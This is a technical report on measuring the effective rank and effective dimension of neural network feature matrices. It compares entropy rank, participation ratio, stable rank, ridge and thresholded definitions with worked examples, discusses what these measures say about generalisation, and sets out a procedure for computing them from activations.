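# Effective rank and effective dimension of neural network features: measuring them, following them through training, and judging what they say about generalisation

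## Feature matrices, their spectra and the puzzle of generalisation

Effective rank and effective dimension estimate how many directions contain most of the variation in a set of points. In research on neural networks, the points are a network's internal responses to its inputs. A layer that turns each image into 512 numbers could spread a set of images over 512 independent directions, but nearly all of the variation might lie in twenty. Training often lowers the count. Many researchers take a low count as a sign, or even a cause, of good performance on new data, while others have found that a high count predicts it.

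A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each sum with its nonlinear function is a neuron, and its output is an activation. The weights are the network's parameters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The goal is good performance on examples outside the training set, which researchers estimate on a separate test set.

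### From inputs to a feature matrix

Take a layer with two input numbers and three neurons. The first neuron copies the first number, the second neuron copies the second number, and the third neuron adds them. The nonlinearity is the common ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the four inputs (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), the weights and the resulting activations are

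$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&2\\2&1&3&2\\3&3&6&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each layer of a deep network has a feature matrix $F$, with one row per neuron and one column per input. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) defines these matrices recursively as $F_l=\sigma_l(W_lF_{l-1})$, where $F_0$ is the raw data, $W_l$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma_l$ is its nonlinearity. Some papers use the transpose, which has the same singular values.

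The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. A result about the rank of the weight matrix $W$ does not by itself establish the rank of $F$, which also depends on the inputs. $W$ has rank 2 whatever the data. $F$ has rank 2 for these four inputs, but it would have rank 1 if all four were positive multiples of (1, 1). If (−1, 2) replaced the last input, $F$ would have rank 3, because the ReLU would set the first neuron to zero and the third activation would no longer be the sum of the other two.

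### The shape of a cloud of points

Each column of $F$ is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a thousand images give a cloud of a thousand points. The cloud can be long in some directions and thin in others.

The Gram matrix $FF^\top$ captures this shape. It has one row and one column per neuron, and each entry is the product of two neurons' activations, summed over all inputs. For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top FF^\top u$ is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along $u$. The first eigenvector is the direction that maximises this sum, and each later eigenvector maximises it among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. These maximum sums are the eigenvalues, and in decreasing order they form the spectrum. The singular values of $F$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

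In the example, the eigenvalues are 105, 1 and 0, with eigenvectors along (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1) respectively. The first direction accounts for about 99% of the eigenvalue sum, the second for about 1%, and the third for none.

To get the covariance matrix, we subtract each neuron's mean activation before forming the Gram matrix, then divide by the number of inputs. Its eigenvalues here are 2.25, 0.25 and 0. The ratio of the first to the second is 9, compared with 105 for the Gram matrix, because most of the large Gram eigenvalue came from the cloud's distance from the origin rather than its spread. The choice of matrix can therefore change an effective rank considerably.

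The matrix $F^\top F$ compares inputs instead of neurons. It has one row and one column per input, and the same nonzero eigenvalues as $FF^\top$. The literature on kernels (functions that score how similar two inputs are) uses matrices of this kind, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats the two views as equivalent.

Ordinary rank describes such clouds poorly because tiny changes can alter it. Changing a single entry of $F$ from 4 to 4.01 raises the rank from 2 to 3, although the third eigenvalue is only about 0.00003, compared with about 105.08 and 1 for the other two. Real activations contain noise and rounding error everywhere, so the rank of a real feature matrix equals the number of neurons or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller, except in special cases such as neurons that never fire. An effective rank takes into account the size of each eigenvalue,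 not just whether it is zero. Li and Xu describe theirs as "a smoothed, spectrum-aware notion of rank".

### Random labels

The generalisation gap is test error minus training error (or test loss minus training loss). Classical learning theory bounds this gap using the capacity of a model class, which is how flexibly its models can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low enough for the amount of data, training error is, with high probability, close to true error for every model in the class at once. A network with more parameters than training examples seems to fall outside any such guarantee.

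In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the networks again after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common methods for reducing overfitting.

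| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. For Inception, the gap grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90 with no change to the architecture, the optimiser or its settings, so no quantity that depends only on the architecture can explain the increase. Parameter count also fails to explain the differences between networks. The fully connected network has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits the training set equally well, but it is far less accurate on test images. Larger networks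 need not generalise worse, either. When Li and Xu trained residual networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 0.0752 to 0.0576 as the number of parameters rose from 0.27 to 1.72 million.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions, including a random one. Their construction projects the inputs onto a direction along which they all have different positions, which takes $d$ parameters. It then places one neuron's threshold just below each position, which takes $n$ more. Each neuron responds only to inputs above its threshold, so one can set the $n$ output weights in order, with each weight fitting the next label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs.

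The standard capacity measures therefore give uninformative generalisation bounds. Rademacher complexity, for example, is the best agreement that any model in the class reaches with random ±1 labels, averaged over labellings. If the class can fit every labelling, this complexity takes its maximum value of 1 and the bound is trivial. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the now usual conclusion that an informative bound has to use something more, such as norms, compression, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm.

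How deep the puzzle goes is a matter of dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is not special to neural networks and that decades-old theory covers it. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. As for theory, suppose someone gives each model $h$ in a countable list a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training examples,

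$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is expected error and $\hat R$ training error. The length of the list does not appear. A huge network that compresses to a small file can have a large $P(h)$, and hence a good guarantee.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are not satisfied with appeals to simplicity of this kind. They argue that theorems connect the simplicity of a model *class* to generalisation, but they know of none that does so for an individual model, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson's inequality does not really answer them, because it holds for any prior weights, including ones that favour convoluted models. A preference for simple models therefore helps only if simple models happen to suit natural data. Effective rank faces the same objection,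 since it is a property of one trained network on particular inputs. Calling a low value simple does not show that it goes with good generalisation, which needs separate evidence.

There is still a reason to look at rank in particular. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) says the field is searching for a measure of complexity that gradient training lowers even when the training objective doesn't include it, and that is low for predictors that fit natural data. Researchers first favoured norms, which measure overall size. Razin proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified linear network, training can drive every norm of the learned matrix towards infinity while its rank falls towards the minimum. However, this result concerns the rank of the network's whole input-output map, not the rank of a feature matrix.

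### Feature learning and the lazy regime

Whether training can change the spectrum of the features at all depends on how the network trains. Feature learning is training that changes the hidden representations. Definitions vary, but according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, all of them require at minimum that the hidden activations on a given input move away from their values at initialisation. In the lazy regime they hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training as training in which the network $f$ keeps behaving like its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

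$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Lazy training has been traced to the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, the weights need to move only by about $1/\alpha$ to fit the data. These small movements add up at the output, while each hidden activation stays close to its initial value. Training therefore barely changes the feature matrix, and its spectrum reflects the random weights and the inputs but hardly the task. Networks that do learn features can end up with fewer feature directions than lazy ones, as *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports for a toy problem.

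Good practical image classifiers are not lazy. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 91.0% test accuracy from a wide residual network with ordinary training and 56.7% from its linearised version. The linearised network reached only 55.0% on its training images, so its generalisation gap was slightly negative, against 8.4 points for the ordinary network. Ranking the two by gap alone would therefore favour the much less accurate one. A bound on the gap explains good test accuracy only when training error is also low.

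Strong feature learning does not guarantee useful features. In a 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues present their randomisation experiments as a test for proposed measures of generalisation, since a measure that explains generalisation should differ between true and random labels. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied this kind of test to several measures of feature learning. One of them, closely related to effective rank, counts how many leading components of the last-layer features are needed to reproduce 95% of the trained function. It did not distinguish true from shuffled labels on CIFAR-10.

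Self-supervised training uses no labels. The targets come from the inputs, as when a network predicts the next word of a text or matches two crops of the same photograph. Researchers then often judge the features by fitting a simple classifier to them for a later task. Good performance here means high accuracy on that task, not a small generalisation gap, and this difference is probably one reason papers on effective rank can seem to contradict each other.

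### Three meanings of "complexity measure"

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses "complexity measure" to mean a quantity that should be lower when the generalisation gap is smaller. People make three different claims about such quantities.

One claim is that the quantity appears in a proved upper bound on the generalisation gap. The proof may be correct and the bound still too loose to be informative. A guarantee that the error rate is below 300%, for example, is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Jiang and colleagues judged almost all existing bounds vacuous in this sense on current deep learning tasks. They also studied the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector), which is a central term in a well-known bound. A larger product makes that bound looser, but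 they found that it correlated strongly with better generalisation.

Another claim is that the quantity correlates with test performance. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks while varying seven hyperparameters (settings the experimenter picks, such as depth and learning rate), and checked how well each of 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap. A hyperparameter may change both the measure and the gap, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. Their example is a measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the gap, on a scale from −1 to 1, would be 0.362 over the whole pool but would average 0.11 across comparisons that change one hyperparameter at a time.

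Averages can also hide failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, call for measures that hold up across settings, which many do not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm, a measure computed from the weights, while a residual network trained. With SGD, the path norm fell slowly after the network reached 100% training accuracy. With Adam, another common optimiser, it rose about a hundredfold during training and was still rising after the network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error stayed on a comparable scale in both runs.

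The strongest claim is causal, that changing the quantity while holding everything else fixed changes test performance. The obvious experiment is to add the quantity to the loss as a penalty. Jiang and colleagues point out that a negative result is hard to interpret, because the penalty may make optimisation harder, or ordinary training may already lower the quantity so that the penalty has no further effect. A positive result is also hard to interpret, because a penalty rarely changes only the quantity it targets.

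A quantity can appear in a valid generalisation bound without predicting how well networks generalise. It can also predict generalisation well across a set of networks even though changing it has no effect on generalisation. This report therefore treats proofs, correlations and interventions as separate kinds of evidence about effective rank.

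## Choosing a definition of effective rank or effective dimension

A reported effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it. The formulas in use come from signal processing, statistics, ecology and learning theory, and they can give very different values for the same features. For example, a feature matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has ordinary rank 4, and its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 16, 4, 1 and 1. At the settings compared below, the effective rank or dimension of these features ranges from 1.38 to 4, depending on the definition. Some definitions have an adjustable cut-off or penalty, and other settings can give values outside that range.

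### Entropy effective rank

The best-known definition began as an optimisation trick. Many signal-processing methods tune a parameter until some matrix loses rank, but rank jumps between whole numbers, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. The usual workaround was to guess the final rank $N$ and shrink the singular value numbered $N+1$, which is sensitive to noise and uses only one number from the spectrum. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them, treating the results as probabilities and taking the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

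$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \operatorname{erank}(F)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Since $k$ equal probabilities have entropy $\log k$, taking the exponential converts entropy to a count, so $k$ equal singular values have effective rank $k$. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. In the example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the effective rank is $2^{1.75}\approx 3.36$.

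The same formula applied to the eigenvalues gives 2.28. Eigenvalues are squared singular values, and squaring widens the gaps between them, so the eigenvalue version is never larger. Current papers use "effective rank" for both. *OpticalRec* (2026), on recommendation systems, uses singular values, while *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), on brain connectivity, uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

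Roy and Vetterli's own justification supports using eigenvalues to describe a cloud of features. It rests on a 1960 theorem by Campbell about random vectors with known variances along orthogonal directions. Campbell considered all products of the components of $R$ independent vectors of this kind. He showed that, as $R$ grows, some number $K$ of coefficients is enough to approximate these products with vanishing error, and that $K^{1/R}$ tends to the exponential of the entropy of the normalised variances. Each vector therefore has that many significant coefficients on average. Roy and Vetterli use a matrix's singular values as the variances, but in a cloud of features the variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The singular-value version is still a legitimate measure, and it responds more to low-variance directions, but Campbell's theorem does not justify reading it as a count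 of the cloud's significant dimensions.

Roy and Vetterli also proved that the effective rank of the sum of two positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) is at most the sum of their effective ranks. Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, and pooling two datasets adds their Gram matrices. The eigenvalue version of effective rank for the pooled data is therefore at most the sum of the values for the separate datasets. In a classification task, for example, the value for the whole dataset is at most the sum of the values for the individual classes.

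### One family: rank, entropy rank, participation ratio and stable rank

Shannon entropy belongs to a larger family, the Rényi entropies, which have an adjustable order $q$. Their exponentials are

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

with limits taken at $q=0$, 1 and ∞. Ecologists have used these numbers since Hill's work in 1973 to express a community's diversity as an effective number of species, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains in a tutorial on the subject. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, write out the matrix versions for both singular values and their squares. Four orders give familiar quantities.

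| Order $q$ | Name when computed on eigenvalues | Formula | Example, eigenvalues | Same order, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary rank | number of nonzero $\lambda_i$ | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i\log p_i)$ | 2.28 | 3.36 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$ | 484/274 = 1.77 | 2.91 |
| ∞ | Stable rank | $\sum\lambda_i/\lambda_1$ | 22/16 = 1.38 | 2 |

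Raising the order gives more weight to large eigenvalues, so the effective rank either falls or stays the same. The entropy of $r$ nonzero probabilities is at most $\log r$, so the entropy rank cannot exceed the rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio cannot exceed the entropy rank. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\log\sum p_i^2\ge\sum p_i\log p_i$. The stable rank cannot exceed the participation ratio because $\sum p_i^2\le p_1$, where $p_1$ is the largest probability. All four measures are equal when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

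This order holds within one spectrum, but the measures can still rank two networks differently. Suppose network A has half its eigenvalue sum in one direction and the other half spread evenly over a hundred more, while network B has four equal eigenvalues. All three measures equal 4 for B. For A, the entropy rank is 20, the participation ratio is 3.96, and the stable rank is 2. Which network uses more directions depends on how much the hundred weak directions should count.

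Researchers arrived at the participation ratio and the stable rank without starting from entropy. Neuroscientists and physicists often use the participation ratio to count dominant modes. It takes little computation, because $\sum\lambda_i$ is the trace of the Gram matrix and $\sum\lambda_i^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, so no eigenvalues are needed. Kirkpatrick proposed the stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, in 2009. Del Giudice recommends order 1 (the entropy rank) for general use and order 2 (the participation ratio) for a conservative estimate, and advises against order ∞ (the stable rank) because it depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest one. For example, the spectra (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0) both have stable rank 2, but their entropy ranks are 2 and 2.83.

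That advice is sound for describing data, but it misses why theorists like the stable rank. It is a ratio of two norms, the quantities that appear naturally in proofs about random matrices, and Thépaut and Verzelen cite its use by Koltchinskii and Lounici in such results. (The theory of benign overfitting, which comes later, uses similar ratios for the tail of the spectrum.)

### Counting above a cut-off

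A more direct approach is the thresholded rank, which counts the eigenvalues above a chosen cut-off. For the example, it is 2 at a cut-off of 2. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists similar rules, such as the "elbow rank", which counts the singular values above the bend in their plotted curve. With any hard cut-off, the count jumps when a value crosses it. If the third eigenvalue rose from 1.99 to 2.01, the thresholded rank would go from 2 to 3 although the cloud had barely changed. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* prefers the entropy rank partly because it varies smoothly and needs no threshold, which makes values easier to compare across datasets.

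Research on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, often uses a relative cut-off. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted it from work by Yang and colleagues. It is the smallest number of singular values whose sum reaches a share $1-\delta$ of the total:

$$\operatorname{srank}_\delta(F)=\min\Big\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i}\ge 1-\delta\Big\},\qquad \delta=0.01.$$

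Kumar and colleagues studied networks that estimate future reward as a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, and they wanted to know how many components were available for fitting those estimates. In the example, the first three singular values make up only 7/8 of the sum, so the result is 4. The result depends on $\delta$ and on whether the singular values are squared. At $\delta=0.1$ the singular values still give 4, but the same rule applied to the eigenvalues gives 2, because the two largest, 16 and 4, make up 91% of their total of 22. The name "srank" is also used inconsistently. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* cites work that uses it for a close relative of the participation ratio.

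The ridge effective dimension replaces the sharp line with a gradual one. Ridge regression fits weights $w$ by least squares with an added penalty $\mu\|w\|^2$. The penalty shrinks the fit along the $i$-th eigenvector by the factor $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, and the ridge effective dimension adds up these factors:

$$d_\mu=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}.$$

A direction with an eigenvalue far above $\mu$ contributes almost 1, one with an eigenvalue equal to $\mu$ contributes 1/2, and one with an eigenvalue far below $\mu$ contributes almost nothing. At $\mu=1$ the example gives 0.94 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 2.74. David MacKay arrived at this sum in the early 1990s as the number of well-determined parameters in a Bayesian model, meaning those determined more by the data than by the prior. Tong Zhang, and later Caponnetto and De Vito, used it to bound the error of kernel regression, where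 it takes the place of the number of parameters in ordinary regression. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) uses "effective dimension" for a different quantity, the entropy rank on eigenvalues, and credits Hill.

Li and Xu use a pair of definitions. Their effective rank $r$ is a thresholded rank, the number of eigenvalues with $\lambda_kR^2\ge n\varepsilon^2/2$. Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $R$ is a limit on the norm of the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a resolution, the size of difference between two networks' outputs that one is prepared to ignore. Their effective dimension is

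$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r}\log\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

A neuron in the next layer multiplies the features by its weights. Moving those weights a distance $R$ along the $k$-th eigenvector changes the neuron's weighted sum by $R^2\lambda_k/n$ in mean square. If that is below $\varepsilon^2/2$, the formula leaves that direction out. Otherwise, the number of distinguishable settings of the weights along that direction is roughly proportional to $R\sqrt{\lambda_k/n}/\varepsilon$. The formula adds the logarithms of these numbers, so it is closer to a description length than to a count of directions. Li and Xu trace it to work by Even and Massoulié in 2021 on how many ellipsoids it takes to cover a ball.

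In the example, setting $n\varepsilon^2/R^2=4$ puts the cut-off at 2. Two directions are above it, and the effective dimension is $\tfrac12\log 32+\tfrac12\log 8=2.77$, which is more than the number of directions that contribute to it. Li and Xu build a complexity measure called Riemannian Dimension from this formula, which is best discussed with the generalisation bounds.

### What happens when the features grow

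All four eigenvalues become ten times as large if every activation grows by a factor of about 3.16. The same happens with a Gram matrix that isn't divided by the number of inputs if the dataset becomes ten times as large and the new inputs resemble the old ones.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 16, 4, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 160, 40, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 3.36 | 3.36 |
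| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Stable rank | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Cumulative rank, $\delta=0.01$ | 4 | 4 |
| Ridge effective dimension, $\mu=1$ | 2.74 | 3.79 |
| Thresholded rank, cut-off 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Li and Xu's effective dimension, $n\varepsilon^2/R^2=4$ | 2.77 | 8.07 |

The measures that depend only on the proportions of the spectrum do not change. The other three rise, and Li and Xu's dimension reaches twice the ordinary rank. A thresholded rank may therefore rise during training only because the activations became larger.

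Scale dependence can be useful. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty fits more directions when the features are larger, so a measure meant to predict its behaviour should depend on scale. Measures with a fixed cut-off can also fall below 1, whereas scale-free measures are at least 1 for any nonzero matrix. For instance, the original example has a ridge effective dimension of 0.20 at $\mu=100$. This helps interpret Li and Xu's report that most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 compress to an effective rank near zero. Such a layer still has active neurons, but its eigenvalues lie below the chosen resolution.

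### RankMe and the problem of comparing papers

In 2023 Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, the entropy effective rank of a self-supervised model's representations, as a way to judge their quality without labels. The name is now used for two formulas. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) computes RankMe from the singular values of the representation matrix, while *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

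The difference is much larger on realistic spectra than on the four-number example. Arputharaj and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of many networks' representations roughly follow a power law, often with the $i$-th eigenvalue about proportional to $1/i$. For 512 neurons whose eigenvalues are exactly proportional to $1/i$, the singular-value version is about 410 and the eigenvalue version about 117. The participation ratio is 28 and the stable rank 6.8. A reader who compared a RankMe of 410 from one paper with 117 from another could conclude that one model uses more than three times as many directions, even though the spectra are identical. No formula converts one version into the other, because their relation depends on the whole spectrum.

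Width also matters. Doubling the number of neurons to 1,024 while keeping the same $1/i$ decay raises the eigenvalue version from 117 to 182. Li and colleagues report the power-law exponent alongside RankMe, and the exponent does not change with width in this way. Papers also differ in which layer they measure. Garrido and colleagues measured the output of the projector, a small network that sits on top of the model during self-supervised training. Developers usually discard the projector afterwards, so Arputharaj and colleagues measure the layer beneath it.

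### Different effective ranks for the same function

Rotating a set of feature vectors doesn't change its singular values, so it doesn't change any measure in this section. Most other linear maps do change these measures. Roy and Vetterli point out that among the elementary row and column operations (swapping two rows, multiplying a row by a number, adding a multiple of one row to another, and the same for columns), only swaps preserve the effective rank of every matrix.

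This is awkward because a network can undo such a map in its next layer. Consider two neurons, two inputs and an output that adds the two activations. Now shrink the second neuron's activation to a tenth and multiply its outgoing weight by ten:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad w=(1,\,1)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad F'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad w'=(1,\,10).$$

The output is (1, 1) in both cases. For $F$, the entropy rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 2. For $F'$, the entropy rank is 1.36 on singular values and 1.06 on eigenvalues, the participation ratio is 1.02 and the stable rank is 1.01. An ordinary ReLU network allows this change because dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten divides its activation by ten, and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten then restores the original function on every input.

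More generally, one can replace $F$ with $AF$ and the next layer's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $A$. One choice of $A$ makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal, so every member of the Rényi family equals the ordinary rank. Another stretches one direction until every member of positive order is close to 1. Of the quantities defined so far, only the ordinary rank is unchanged by all such maps. Standardising each neuron to unit variance, as Del Giudice discusses for variables with arbitrary units, removes the effect of rescaling single neurons but makes the result depend on rotations.

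Adding features that the output layer ignores can also change the effective rank without changing the function. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, tried this on trained image classifiers. One experiment used OfficeHome and PACS, two image collections that each span four domains, such as photographs or clip art. Sevetlidis appended four coordinates encoding the domain to the 512 features and gave them no influence on the output, so every prediction stayed the same. A simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the domain from the OfficeHome features rose from 66.7% to 100%, but the average effective rank rose only from 73.6 to 74.0. On PACS, the average effective rank rose from 13.8 to 13.9.

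Appending 128 random coordinates to a CIFAR-10 network's features had a far larger effect, raising the effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7, again without changing any prediction. Appending a learned code of the same length, which carried information about image transformations, raised it only to 20.1. Effective rank depends only on how variance is distributed, so adding noise can raise it more than adding information does.

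A network's accuracy, or even its complete input-output behaviour, therefore does not determine its effective rank. Effective rank may still carry information about how a network was trained, because training favours some networks over others that compute the same function. In the two-neuron example, a penalty on the squared output weights would be 2 for $w$ and 101 for $w'$, so it would favour $w$. More generally, Sevetlidis notes that initialisation, regularisation and early stopping can select among such networks. Comparisons of effective rank are safest between networks with the same architecture, normalisation and training procedure.

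### Intrinsic dimension is a different quantity

All the measures so far describe how a cloud of points spreads along straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is the local dimension of the surface on which the points lie, which may be curved. For example, a helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. But if the helix has many turns and equal spread along all three axes, its covariance matrix has three nearly equal eigenvalues and its effective rank is close to 3.

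Effective dimension can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. Points that fill a long, thin ellipsoid have intrinsic dimension 3 because they can vary in three directions, but one such ellipsoid in Del Giudice's tutorial has an entropy rank of 1.5. Del Giudice therefore warns against treating effective dimension as a rough version of intrinsic dimension. An invertible linear map can stretch a surface without changing its number of local directions, so the true intrinsic dimension stays the same.

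Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be wrong even for simple shapes. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, tested two popular nearest-neighbour estimators on up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1. Neither recovered this value, and the estimate from one of them, TwoNN, diverged as they added points. TwoNN compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions. On an evenly spaced curve, the neighbours on either side of a point are almost equally far away, so TwoNN gives a very high estimate. An estimator based on the shortest tree connecting all the points did recover 1. Adding points to a curve hardly lengthens this tree, whereas on a two-dimensional surface its length grows with the square root of the number of points.

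### Matching the definition to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable definition | What to state or watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Describing how evenly a layer's variance is spread | Entropy rank on covariance eigenvalues | Centring, layer and width |
| Noticing the loss of faint directions | Entropy rank on singular values | Noise can inflate it, and eigenvalue results are not comparable |
| A cheap, conservative count of dominant directions | Participation ratio | A long tail of weak directions barely registers |
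| Proofs about random matrices | Stable rank | Only the sum and the largest eigenvalue matter |
| Comparison with reinforcement-learning results | Cumulative rank | The value of $\delta$, and whether the singular values are squared |
| Predicting how ridge or kernel regression will behave on the features | Ridge effective dimension | The penalty, the feature scale and any division by the number of inputs |
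| The complexity term in a generalisation bound | Li and Xu's effective dimension | $R$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$; the value can exceed the ordinary rank |
| The number of local degrees of freedom on a curved surface | Intrinsic dimension | The estimator and its assumptions about sampling |

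## Computing effective rank from a finite sample of activations

Computing effective rank requires building a matrix from a trained network's activations, and the layer, inputs, centring and sample size used to build it can each change the value as much as the choice of formula can.

### The procedure

1. Choose the layer. For a classifier trained on labels, the usual choice is the penultimate layer, which feeds the final linear classifier. In self-supervised models, the choice is between the projector and the encoder beneath it. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, used the projector's output to predict how well the encoder's features would do on later tasks. That requires having the projector, and public repositories typically offer only the encoder, as Arputharaj and colleagues point out. The projector can also be wider than the encoder. In one experiment by Garrido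 and colleagues, the encoder had 2,048 outputs and the projector 8,192, and some ranks came out above 2,048. They counted these as 2,048, although a nonlinear projector can really add linear directions.

2. Choose the inputs. Training inputs suit questions about the training sample, such as the value of a generalisation bound. Held-out inputs show how the features spread on new data. Garrido and colleagues compared ranks on the pretraining images with ranks on other datasets. Across models the two had correlations above 0.99, but the entropy rank was about 50% lower on the other datasets. The ordering of models therefore carried over while the values did not.

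3. Record the activations. Deep-learning libraries allow forward hooks, functions that run whenever a layer produces an output and can save a copy. Li and Xu put one on every nonlinearity and, where pooling followed, kept the pooled output instead. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. With 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, flattening gives 16,384 numbers per image, while averaging over positions gives 16. Flattening keeps location, so the same pattern in two places counts as two directions. Pooling suits a layer whose successor receives only the averages. For text, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, kept only the last token of each sentence (a token is a word or piece of a word), which gives one column per sentence whatever its length. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity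 in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses every token in a batch. That gives many more columns, but neighbouring tokens are not independent samples.

4. Decide whether to subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs. This is the right default for describing how a set of inputs spreads out. Subtracting each input's mean over the neurons is a different operation and generally gives a different dimension.

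5. Decompose the matrix and apply the formula. One can take the singular values of $F$ directly, or the eigenvalues of $FF^\top$ or $F^\top F$, whichever is smaller. The direct route preserves weak directions better, because forming a Gram matrix squares the singular values and pushes small ones below rounding error. A standard rule, which Garrido and colleagues quote, treats a singular value as zero if it is below the largest one times the longer side of the matrix times about $10^{-7}$ (for 32-bit numbers). For 25,600 inputs and 2,048 neurons, that is about 0.26% of the largest singular value.

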